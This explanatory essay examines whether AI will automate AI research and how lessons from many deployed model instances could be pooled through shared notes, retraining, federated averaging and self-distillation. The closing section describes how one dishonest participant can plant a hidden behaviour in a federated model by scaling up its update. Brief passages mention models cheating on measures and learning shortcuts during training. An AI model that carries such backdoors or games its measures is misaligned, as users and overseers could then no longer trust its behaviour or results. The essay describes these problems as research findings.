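A test that gives a model one attempt and no feedback can't separate poor learning from poor judgement, because the model has little chance to learn. Patel could say that the models lacked what Epoch's staff had learned over months on the job, and for some tasks he may be right. But one failure in the October round looks like poor judgement. GPT-6 Astra set the token limit in an experiment so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented this as a discovery about the models it was testing, a mistake that a careful researcher could catch on the first day. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart is harder to classify, because the model had many examples of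 Epoch's style and still didn't follow them.

To find out how much the lack of continual learning matters, Epoch would have to repeat the tasks with feedback and compare models that keep what they learn with models that start afresh each time. A new employee's first attempt would also be a useful comparison. Some tasks won't need continual learning. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

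## Whether automated AI research would come first

In 2025, Patel thought AI might become superintelligent by working in ordinary jobs and pooling what it learned there. By November 2026, he expected the breakthrough to happen inside the AI companies. He expected AI systems to first match the best human AI researchers and develop much better learning algorithms, then spread into other jobs and learn them quickly. If he is right, it matters little for now whether the thousand AI accountants pool their lessons, because each firm will later get a model that can learn from a single explanation, as a good bookkeeper does.

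Others think that research in a data centre can't produce a good AI accountant, however fast the research goes, because the experience an accountant needs can only be gained on the job.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

Patel cites figures from three organisations. The most important come from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. As Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

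The doubling is a rough estimate from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump in ability with no change of pace afterwards. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released.

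Outsiders also can't check the main reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's overall capability can be written as $E = A \times C$, where $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms and $C$ is the computing power used in training. The growth rate of $E$ is the sum of the growth rates of $A$ and $C$. If the two used to grow equally fast and $C$ still grows as before, $A$ has to grow three times as fast for $E$ to grow twice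 as fast.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine, then raises her guess to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. The similarity between these last two figures is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra's estimate depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If labour counted for two-thirds of research and experiments for one-third, tripling progress would take only about five times the labour.

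OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the company's public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, equivalent to about one agent per person running day and night. Experiments per researcher were at a record high, although OpenAI also had much more computing power than a year earlier.

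People still directed the agents' work. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the agents' output, and people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably isn't growing as fast as its usage figures.

Anthropic published a similar measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet IT之家. None of the measured work ran without people. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and had Claude investigate how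 staff carried them out. A separate instance of Claude assigned the ratings, so Claude was in effect grading its own contribution. A quarter of the work may also account for much less than a quarter of the progress if people kept the most important decisions.

This is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but weaker evidence that the process will sustain itself. In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, that labour has to produce more useful research, and that research has to produce better models. METR's findings made him much more confident about the first stage. He also thinks they refute the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold research back, since progress doubled without hitting that limit. Research could still hit the limit later.

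### Why AI research may suit AI

Patel expects the acceleration to continue because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Mathematics suits AI because a computer can often check an answer, so a model can attempt a problem thousands of times and learn which attempts worked.

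The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has started to automate proof but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts that AI has progressed faster on problems with checkable answers. He replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities Ord describes, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes its models better or cheaper to train, and can run an experiment to find out.

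His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Its central component, attention, lets a model relate distant parts of a text to each other. Researchers already knew attention was useful, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A tireless system that knew every paper might have found this combination of ideas sooner. But it would also have had to test many combinations that nobody remembers because they didn't work, and large experiments are expensive.

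John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, told Patel in September that research still stalls wherever models have poor judgement or can't check their own work. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user a hundred times as productive.

Cindy Wu, a critic on X, made a related objection to Patel's essay. Before an AI can improve on a measure, someone has to define one that it can't satisfy by cheating, and she thinks this is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures already exist. One is a model's error in predicting text it has never seen, which pre-training is designed to reduce. Researchers could also measure how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

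None of these measures would show whether an AI accountant can spot a dishonest supplier. Patel argues that they don't need to, because a better way of learning tends to help everywhere. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it also proved good at predicting text and generating images. Developers first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the same methods then helped in many other fields.

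Wu also said that much of AI progress comes from data, and Patel agrees. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared the training data and model designs of 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. But most of the improvement in public datasets came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in any other subject. Automated researchers could presumably do the same. This is a good answer to Wu's point where there is plenty of text to filter or imitate, as there is for pre-training, but not for work that nobody has recorded.

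Another critic, a reader called Jim, uses AI at work every day. He wasn't seeing anything like what Patel described, and asked whether Patel had a real job. Patel concedes that AI is still worse than humans at almost everything, and that the well-defined programming it does best is a very small part of the economy, so Jim's experience is what he would expect. But he argues that this narrow skill matters because AI research depends on it, and AI research improves the next model at everything. He says GPT-6 is also narrow but does nearly everything far better than GPT-3, and that automated researchers could make that much progress in a single year.

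The comparison with GPT-3 may be too generous. Developers got from GPT-3 to GPT-6 with better algorithms, but also with far more computing power and a great deal of new training material made by people. Automated researchers would need to make the same progress in a year, while computing power and human-made training material grew much more slowly.

### Skills that may require real work

In May 2026, before Patel changed his mind, Tom Reed published *The Goodhart Singularity*, which defends a view close to Patel's earlier one. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research, but he thinks AI systems that improve themselves in isolation would get better at the developer's tests without getting much better at the work those tests are meant to measure.

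Reed believes models become good at what they practise. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam yet be far from able to practise law, and could still lose at tic-tac-toe. Developers also behave as if skills have to be added separately. Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI, says each task is a week's work for one engineer and targets a single failure in a leading model.

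Models have since done well at some tasks they had little chance to practise, such as Epoch's board game. This counts against a strict version of Reed's claim, although a game has written rules and a score, which most jobs lack.

According to Reed, models have nothing to practise on for most jobs. Programming is again the exception, since the code online is the work itself. For other kinds of work, the internet mostly has descriptions and advice, and he compares training on these to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting models to program as well as they do today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help with tasks that have no data, because even a learner that needs a thousandth as much data still needs some.

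A developer could try to simulate the missing experience, but it would have to know whether the simulated work is good. This is hard even in programming. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems.

Markets are harder still to simulate. Reed borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that people reveal what they want through what they do. An AI accountant might propose paying every supplier 30 days later. Some suppliers would accept, some would raise their prices and some would leave, and they may not know what they would do until they receive the proposal. No simulation can contain that information before anyone has it. The argument is strong for prices, negotiations and new products, but weak for routine work such as recording the $9,000 invoice, because the correct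 entries don't depend on anyone's preferences.

The automated researchers might not need to simulate the economy if they could invent an excellent learning algorithm and release it into the world. Reed doubts that the researchers could tell which of two such algorithms was better without a wide range of real problems to test them on.

Reed also concedes that AI companies can get some experience by being their own customers, mainly in programming and in some marketing, communications and legal work. They could even build factories and record the workers, though he expects this to be slow and expensive. By contrast, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that even a system trained entirely in a data centre could have abilities that leave humans little chance of competing with it. Reed and Christiano could both be right, since an AI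 might be formidable in some areas but mediocre at jobs such as accounting.

### Whether a shortage of data would stop the acceleration

The most detailed reply to arguments like Reed's is *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. It first addresses the worry that AI would need millions of examples of every job. It argues that current models might need that many, but automated researchers would be developing a method that learns from as few examples as a person does, or fewer.

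Such a method could work far beyond the tasks its inventors used. AlphaZero, the algorithm that trained neural networks to play chess, also trained them to play Go, even though a network that has learned only chess plays Go badly. Similarly, human learning evolved on the savannah, yet people can learn string theory. Forethought suggests developing a method on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. Trying it on a few real jobs would provide a final check. This answers Reed's doubt about choosing between algorithms fairly well, because digital tasks already vary widely.

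But AlphaZero still had to play millions of games of Go, which was possible because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. Nobody can simulate a thousand suppliers that way, so Forethought's reply depends heavily on sample efficiency. Forethought is unsure whether training a model from scratch will ever be as efficient as human learning, and says it's unclear how much sample efficiency has improved so far. It expects some other method to work, such as much better learning within the context window or synthetic examples built around a few real ones, but offers no demonstration.

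A shortage of data could also slow AI research. Developers have relied on ever larger amounts of training data, which can't keep growing as fast. Forethought replies that the expected acceleration comes from better software, which by definition achieves the same ability with less data and computing power. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment.

The quality of the data is a bigger problem. Today developers can pay experts to show how they work. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its training. Once AI is better than any expert, it has to produce better examples than any person has made, perhaps by thinking about each one for much longer. Models would also have little data on new techniques. They learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, but a technique that an AI invented last week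 would have only a handful of write-ups. Models that learn slowly might use it worse than the older technique it was meant to replace.

Forethought thinks these problems would slow every step by a similar proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still speeds up. Forethought thinks a shortage of data is unlikely to make the whole acceleration take more than twice as long.

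The weak point is the assumption that the penalty stays the same. If good data became harder to make at each step, so that the improvements took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long as planned, each would take 18 months and there would be no acceleration. Forethought gives reasons to expect a steady penalty, mainly that each new technique starts with equally little written about it. But nobody has measured the penalty for AI research beyond the level of human experts.

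Computing power may be a more serious limit than data. Suppose the efficiency of AI software, $A$, depends on all the research done so far, $R$, so that $A \propto R^r$. If AI does all the research, new research arrives at a rate proportional to $A$, which gives

$$\frac{dR}{dt} \propto R^r.$$

Each doubling of $R$ then takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. If $r$ is 1.4, each doubling takes about 24% less time than the last and progress keeps accelerating, whereas if $r$ is 0.7, each takes 23% longer.

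Forethought accepts that some new algorithms may only help models trained with more computing power. If progress were half as fast without that extra power, $r$ would be half as large as current estimates suggest, which could be enough to prevent the explosion. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, similarly told Patel that the evidence doesn't justify high confidence in a long acceleration with a fixed stock of chips and real data.

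Forethought also concedes that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from, but much less material showing how a good researcher decides what to try. OpenAI's figures on planning and human intervention suggest this gap remains.

An efficient learner produced by automated research would still have to learn people's jobs. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. That would probably cover most of what an ordinary bookkeeper does. It wouldn't include how suppliers respond to a policy that none of their firms had tried, so Reed's point about markets still holds for some of the most valuable decisions.

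Firms may also refuse to share such recordings, since the resulting AI could help their competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to offer very high prices for them, or to train a separate model for each firm and use it nowhere else, though such models would learn more slowly. Forethought still guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year, because a firm could hardly keep refusing once a rival had adopted the AI.

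### Sudden arrival or gradual improvement

If Patel and Forethought are right, ordinary businesses may notice little while the most important progress happens. AI accountants would keep making familiar mistakes, as Jim's tools do, until a new generation could learn the job in weeks. Employment and output figures from the preceding years would be of little use in predicting the change. A firm that had spent time teaching its AI accountant would have a smaller advantage than it expected, because its competitors could buy a system that learned the same things almost at once.

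Some of the economy would still change slowly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's caution that even self-improving AI would have to wait decades to find out what a drug does over decades of use.

Reed's argument implies a more gradual change, in which adoption determines how good AI becomes. Each firm that uses an AI accountant and lets the developer learn from it makes the next version more useful, which persuades more firms to use it. Industries that adopt late would get worse AI. Reed thinks AI companies may tire of waiting for customers and take over one line of business after another to get the experience themselves.

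Automated research and learning on the job can also be combined, and the evidence so far fits a combination best. Automated research might cut the number of examples a job requires from a million to a thousand, but firms would still have to supply the thousand. Routine accounting would then change quickly, while work that depends on customers' reactions would take longer.

### What would settle the question

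A direct test would apply a learning method developed only on code and mathematics to accounting software the model had never seen, giving the model the same instruction a new employee gets. Reed's case would be much weaker if the model became competent about as fast as the employee, and much stronger if developers had to build a new set of practice tasks for every piece of software.

Tests of work that computers can't easily check can also help show whether Patel or Reed is right. METR measured faster progress on well-defined tasks. If Patel is right, scores on open-ended work, such as the research planning in Epoch's tests, will soon start rising faster too, without large new datasets about that work. Reed would expect the gap between the two kinds of task to widen.

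AI companies' purchases may also indicate whether they have an efficient learning algorithm. A company with one has little reason to pay experts in one occupation after another for demonstrations. If a company's spending on demonstrations kept growing after AI had taken over most of its research, it would presumably still need them.

It would also help to compare similar occupations in which firms differ on whether AI developers can train on their work. Suppose most accountancy firms allowed it and most insurance firms refused. If new models got better at insurance just as fast as at accountancy, they couldn't be relying much on experience from the job.

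## How learning from many instances can be combined

Even if every accountancy firm let a developer train on its work, the developer would still have to combine the lessons from a thousand firms in one system. It could share them as text, use them as training data, or merge the weights of models that learned separately. All three methods work best for lessons that many firms have in common, and they tend to lose or weaken lessons that only one firm could teach.

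### Shared notes and skill files

Sharing text is the simplest method. After the bookkeeper explains the deducted credit, the AI accountant writes down the rule, the developer removes the names, and every other instance can look up the rule. Developers can also share skill files, which are folders of instructions and sometimes small programs that a model loads for a certain kind of task.

A written rule works after a single example, and a person can read it, restrict it to firms with standing contracts, or delete it. But it can include only what somebody can put into words, and the library of rules keeps growing. If each of the thousand accountants adds one 40-token rule a week, the library reaches about 2 million tokens in a year. That is roughly twice what leading models could take in at once in mid-2026, so each instance has to search for the rules it needs. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026)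 point out in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* that this search gets harder as experience accumulates, and that a rule meant for another situation can make the model's work worse.

Adding to a model's notes can eventually stop improving its performance. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had small models play two text games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, without telling them the rules. The models added to their notes from one game to the next. They won more often as the notes grew, then stopped improving, which the researchers attributed to the notes crowding the context window. Notes also helped much more than raw records of the same games, so a developer that shared only transcripts would lose most of their value.

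Someone also has to decide how widely each lesson should apply. Arjun Karanam, a co-founder of Trajectory, a start-up that helps other companies' AI agents learn from use, explains his approach in Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*. He says that if a tool keeps failing when the agent uses it in a certain way, the lesson matters to everyone and belongs in the weights. One user's dislike of a feature should stay in that user's context, and a fact such as a company's delisting should stay in text that the model can look up. This approach is sensible when a lesson's scope is obvious, but after a single correction to an AI accountant's work, it may be unclear whether the lesson applies to one supplier, the whole firm or accounting in general.

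### Retraining on records of work

A developer can collect records of what the instances did and train one model on all of them. Cursor's Tab model is the clearest example. Cursor released the version trained this way on 12 September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Patel says in his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that Cursor's Tab learns one objective from its 400 million daily requests. Cursor's own account, by Jackson and colleagues, supports the claim that there is a single objective. But the 400 million includes requests where Tab shows no suggestion, and Cursor doesn't say how many acceptances and rejections Tab learns from.

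The account includes a simplified version of the training signal. Tab gets 0.75 points for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for staying silent. If the programmer would accept with probability $p$, the expected score for making the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so training favours a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of success. Every acceptance or rejection helps to answer the same question, whatever the programmer is working on, and so a huge number of weak signals can add up to a better model.

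The method also needs fresh data, because the calculation is only correct for suggestions made by the model currently being trained. That is why Cursor releases new versions so often.

According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor extended the approach to its Composer model in March 2026. Jackson and colleagues write that each round uses billions of tokens from user interactions and that the signal is too noisy for small batches to show progress. This training loses the reasons behind users' reactions, because programmers who undo an edit hardly ever explain why. Karanam adds that people accept nearly everything a programming agent does and discover several changes later that an earlier one broke the program. He therefore prefers learning from corrections, such as edits and undos, to learning from thumbs-up buttons.

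Other companies sell tools for learning within one organisation. Since 17 November, experts at firms using Microsoft's Foundry platform have been able to rate and comment on records of what their agents did, and the firms can use their own data for reinforcement learning (Dotson, 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models*). Trajectory retrained its customers' models weekly and aimed for hourly updates, according to MediaPost. Trajectory claims that under 24 hours of training raised the share of tasks on a legal test where an open model's work passed every check from 0% to 5.8% (ZenML, 2026). That shows how quickly a developer can specialise a model, but the training used a benchmark, not lessons pooled from law firms.

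### Averaging the weights

Firms may not want to hand over their records at all. Federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced in 2016, lets them keep the records and send only weights. The developer gives every firm the same model. Each firm trains it for a while on its own work and returns the result, and the developer takes an average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^{k}_{t+1}.$$

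Here $w^{k}_{t+1}$ is the set of weights from firm $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples it trained on, and $n$ is the total for all $K$ firms. The developer sends the average back to every firm, and the next round begins.

Averaging the weights of two copies of a model can keep what both copies learned. Consider a toy model with two weights, both starting at 0, that applies a rule whenever that rule's weight is above 0.5. One firm teaches its copy to book deducted credits separately, which raises the credit weight to 2. Another firm teaches its copy to take early-payment discounts, which raises the discount weight to 2. The average of $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ is $(1, 1)$, so the combined model applies both rules.

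Suppose two firms change the same weight in their copies of a model, where a positive value means paying an invoice that has no purchase order and a negative value means holding it. The firm with standing contracts trains the weight to 2, and the other, which has suffered fraud, trains it to −2. Averaging the two values gives 0, which erases both lessons.

Conflicting lessons can both survive averaging if the model's input shows why the firms differ. For example, the model can have a second weight, for contracts, which counts towards payment when the supplier has a standing contract and against it when there is none. The firm with contracts can then get its answer with weights $(1, 1)$, since $1 + 1 = 2$, and the firm that fears fraud can get its answer with $(-1, 1)$, since $-1 - 1 = -2$. The average is $(0, 1)$, so the combined model pays suppliers with contracts and holds the others, though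 each lesson has half its original strength. If the firms train again from this average and combine their results each time, the average moves to $(0, 1.5)$, then $(0, 1.75)$, and approaches the full $(0, 2)$.

Averaging the copies frequently is much safer than letting them train separately for long periods. If each firm's copy takes one small training step between averages, the result is the same as one step of training on all the firms' records together. Hinton described essentially this mechanism for copies in training. But after a month of separate work, the copies' weights may have changed in incompatible ways.

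Andrew Hard and colleagues at Google reported in 2018 that they had used federated averaging across 1.5 million phones to train a model that predicts the next word on a keyboard, using 600 million sentences over 3,000 rounds. That is probably the largest number of separate learners in any well-documented case, though every phone was learning the same task.

### Why different lessons are harder to combine

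Suppose the change that firm $k$ makes to the weights is $s + u_k + e_k$, where $s$ is a lesson that every firm learns, $u_k$ is a lesson that only this firm learns, and $e_k$ is random noise. The average change over $N$ firms is

$$s + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} u_k + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} e_k.$$

When lessons from a thousand firms are averaged, a lesson common to all of them keeps its full strength, while the noise shrinks to about a thirtieth because random errors partly cancel. A lesson from just one firm shrinks to a thousandth, so it becomes harder to distinguish from the noise as more firms join. In the toy model, the weight for such a lesson would rise from 0 to 0.002 in the first round and take about 290 rounds to pass 0.5, even if nothing disturbed it.

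Adding the weight changes instead of averaging them would keep the rare lesson at full strength, but it would also make the common lesson a thousand times too strong. To avoid this, the developer would need to know which lessons are common, and the weights aren't labeled with the lessons they encode.

The same problem affects training on pooled records when those records, unlike Tab's, don't all concern the same question. An AI accountant has to learn one firm's approval rules, how to deal with another's difficult supplier and how a third closes its books, with perhaps one or two examples of each.

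Merging is a way to combine models that have already learned separate skills. The developer subtracts the original weights $w_0$ from each specialist's weights $w_k$, adds up the differences and scales the sum by a number $\lambda$:

$$w_{\text{merged}} = w_0 + \lambda \sum_k (w_k - w_0).$$

Unlike federated averaging, this method takes only one round, and all the specialists must start from the same model. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues tried it in 2022 on image-recognition models. Merging two specialists kept about 99% of their accuracy on average, and merging eight kept about 91%. These are good results for a method that needs so little computation, but eight models is far fewer than a thousand workplaces would produce. Nobody appears to have merged close to a thousand language models with different jobs and kept what each had learned.

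Engram, a start-up that builds models for particular teams, avoids the problem by keeping each team's lessons separate. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, co-founder Jessy Lin says that much of what people want a model to learn is private or conflicts with what others want. Engram therefore trains for each team an adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside a large model. According to Transformer, a common type of adapter takes no more memory than a short phone video.

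Dan Biderman, Lin's co-founder, says that such a model can answer in 100 tokens some questions on which the best general models would spend 100,000. He gives no test results for this. Engram launched with $98 million in funding, according to Quartz (2026), but its work with Microsoft 365 is still a pilot, according to AI Engineer. Separate adapters also keep each lesson at the firm that taught it, so they give up much of what Patel hopes for. (Running many sets of weights costs more too.)

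### Moving a session into the weights

On-policy self-distillation comes closest to moving what a model learned in one session into weights that everyone uses. In Patel's June essay, a user gives the AI a thumbs up at the end of a week's work, and the base model then absorbs what the AI learned.

The method uses one model in two roles. The student sees a task without any record of the session, and the teacher is the same model with the session, or notes on it, in its context window. The student writes an answer. The teacher then goes through that answer and, at each token, computes the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. With a task $x$, a student's answer $y$ and extra context $c$, the quantity to reduce is

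$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities and $D$ measures the difference between them. "On-policy" means that the student, not the teacher, writes the answers it learns from.

In the case of the $9,000 invoice, the student, which doesn't have the bookkeeper's explanation, might give an 80% probability to recording $9,000 and 20% to recording $10,000. The teacher, which has the explanation, might give 5% and 95%. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the student eventually gets the entry right without the explanation in its context window. Nobody has to score the answer, and every token provides some information, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give only one score for a whole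 day's work.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used self-distillation to teach a model facts about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The model then answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and 91% when it could read the right article. On questions that depended on the new facts less directly, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model can therefore use a few hundred thousand tokens of new material almost as well from its weights as from the text itself. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long.

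Self-distillation worked better with larger models. On science questions, it did worse than fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, but beat it by four percentage points with 7 billion and by seven with 14 billion. That is encouraging for leading models, which are far larger. But most workplaces produce messier data than the expert demonstrations used by Shenfeld and colleagues, who leave noisy examples and user conversations for future work.

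Dong and colleagues came closer to learning on the job, since their models learned only from what happened in the games. The models won more often after the notes were moved into their weights than when they were just given the notes. Repeating the process brought further gains. But the models wrote each set of notes from at most 50 games, while moving the notes into the weights took 1,280 or 6,400 games per round. A single firm might not have that many examples of a particular kind of dispute with a supplier.

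Hao and colleagues found a more basic weakness in self-distillation. The teacher can only comment on what the student writes, so it can't help much if the student never gets near the right answer. On mathematics problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, self-distillation barely helped, even though the teacher could solve many of them. Training on answers written by the teacher helped a great deal. Self-distillation was the better method on problems that the student already got right more than 60% of the time.

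They also taught models invented facts, such as the name of a fictional person's coach, with answers of 4 to 32 tokens. Self-distillation took more training for longer answers, apparently because the student had to produce the beginning of an answer before the teacher could help with the rest. This is a problem for pooling, because the most useful lessons to share are often ones that the other copies would never have discovered themselves.

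One remedy is to find the passage where the student went wrong, have the teacher rewrite only that passage, and train the student on the rewrite. This beat the best competing method by 2.65% on programming and by 7.46% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. Random Chaos describes a similar method in Cursor's Composer 2.5, where the developer inserts a corrective hint at the point where the model misbehaved and trains the model to act as if it had seen the hint.

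Long tasks cause more trouble. Ronak Malde, Trajectory's chief executive, said in the talk reported in AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) that training became unstable for models of around 120 billion weights on tasks where they used tools 50 to 100 times. The student model drifted so far from what the teacher model would have done that the teacher kept pushing it back, and the student learned to keep writing "wait" and "but" instead of continuing the task.

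Malde also described how answers leak from the teacher to the student. If a hint reveals that a customer can't log in because a security token has expired, the student may learn to announce expired tokens without investigating. Trajectory has another model rewrite the hint so it only tells the student to check the logs. Malde said that with such fixes the method beat reinforcement learning on a hard test of office work, but he gave no scores. He called the company's current work "pseudo-continual learning", because the data arrives continuously but the updates happen in batches.

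Using self-distillation to pool lessons from a thousand firms would also bring back the conflicts between those lessons. One firm's teacher model might give a 90% probability to paying an invoice without a purchase order, while another's gives 10%. If the student model's input doesn't identify the firm, its best compromise is 50%, which is wrong for both.

### Forgetting earlier lessons

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network stores different abilities in the same weights. Training on supplier disputes changes whichever weights reduce errors on those disputes, even if the changes make the network worse at payroll, which it learned earlier. To limit this, developers can mix old examples into the new training, freeze the main model and train an adapter, or use a method that changes the model as little as possible.

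Self-distillation appeared to reduce how much a model forgets as it learns new skills. Shenfeld and colleagues used it to train one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another, and the model kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill fell as soon as training on the next began. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a version called SDPO. It reported that, relative to what the model gained, learning to program with SDPO did less damage to other abilities than learning with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has a model try each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above average.

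Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found the opposite when they trained models on four subjects in a row. SDPO raised the mathematics score from 33% to 56%, well above GRPO's 45%. But after further training in science, tool use and programming, the mathematics score fell back to 34%, and the tool-use score was 10%, down from 49% before any training. When the teacher kept changing along with the student, the model collapsed almost completely after the third subject. Models trained with GRPO learned less at each stage but finished above their starting level in every category.

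These results don't flatly contradict each other. The SDPO paper tested learning on only one task, and Shenfeld and colleagues gave their teacher expert demonstrations, whereas SDPO relies on feedback. An AI accountant would mostly get feedback and would have to learn far more than four things, so the results from Wang and colleagues seem the better guide. GRPO would be hard to use instead, because it needs several attempts at the same task and a score for each, and an accountant can't send a supplier eight versions of the same email to see which one works.

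Wang and colleagues also found that new training most reduced performance on subjects that were somewhat like the new material. Training on mathematics improved tool use slightly but lowered the score on a test of graduate-level science from 63% to 59%. If this holds for jobs, lessons from a supplier's billing office might harm an AI accountant's work more than lessons from a plumber would, although the billing lessons are also more useful to it.

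Much smaller models have handled longer sequences in industry. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used data from Bosch, where models predict when machines need maintenance. Over five years, 25 new product configurations arrived, and the company couldn't keep all its old sensor data for retraining. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included a separate model for each configuration. So pooling can beat specialisation when the settings are similar enough, though predicting maintenance, like predicting the next word, is one narrow task.

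### Confidential data and sabotage

The other 999 firms would like to know which supplier gives way when a customer threatens to leave, but the firm that found out would want to keep that confidential. Removing names doesn't help much if the remaining details identify the supplier. Models can also reproduce their training data, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2020 when they got GPT-2 to output names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training text. Federated averaging keeps the records at the firm, but the changes to the weights can still reveal information about them.

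Karanam says Trajectory can avoid training directly on customers' data by generating artificial records with similar statistical patterns. This should preserve common lessons reasonably well. It works less well for a lesson that rests on one unusual event, because artificial records that reproduce the event may reveal it, and the lesson is lost if they leave it out.

Differential privacy turns that trade-off into a formula. It limits how far the presence of one firm's data can change the probability of any result:

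$$P(\text{result with the firm}) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(\text{result without the firm}).$$

Suppose $\epsilon = 1$, and a pooled model trained without a firm's data would have a 1% chance of containing a supplier's secret. Adding the firm's data can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. This limit protects the firm well, but it also means the model can learn almost nothing that only this firm knows. The model can still learn a habit that 50 firms have all noticed, because the limit applies to each firm separately and their combined data can have a much larger effect.

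The developer can also help prevent sabotage by capping the size of each firm's change. In a plain average of a thousand firms, each change counts for only a thousandth, but a dishonest firm can multiply its change by a thousand before sending it. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a single participant could use this method to plant a hidden behaviour in a federated model in one round. Even with a cap, a dishonest firm could get around the limit by controlling many small accounts.

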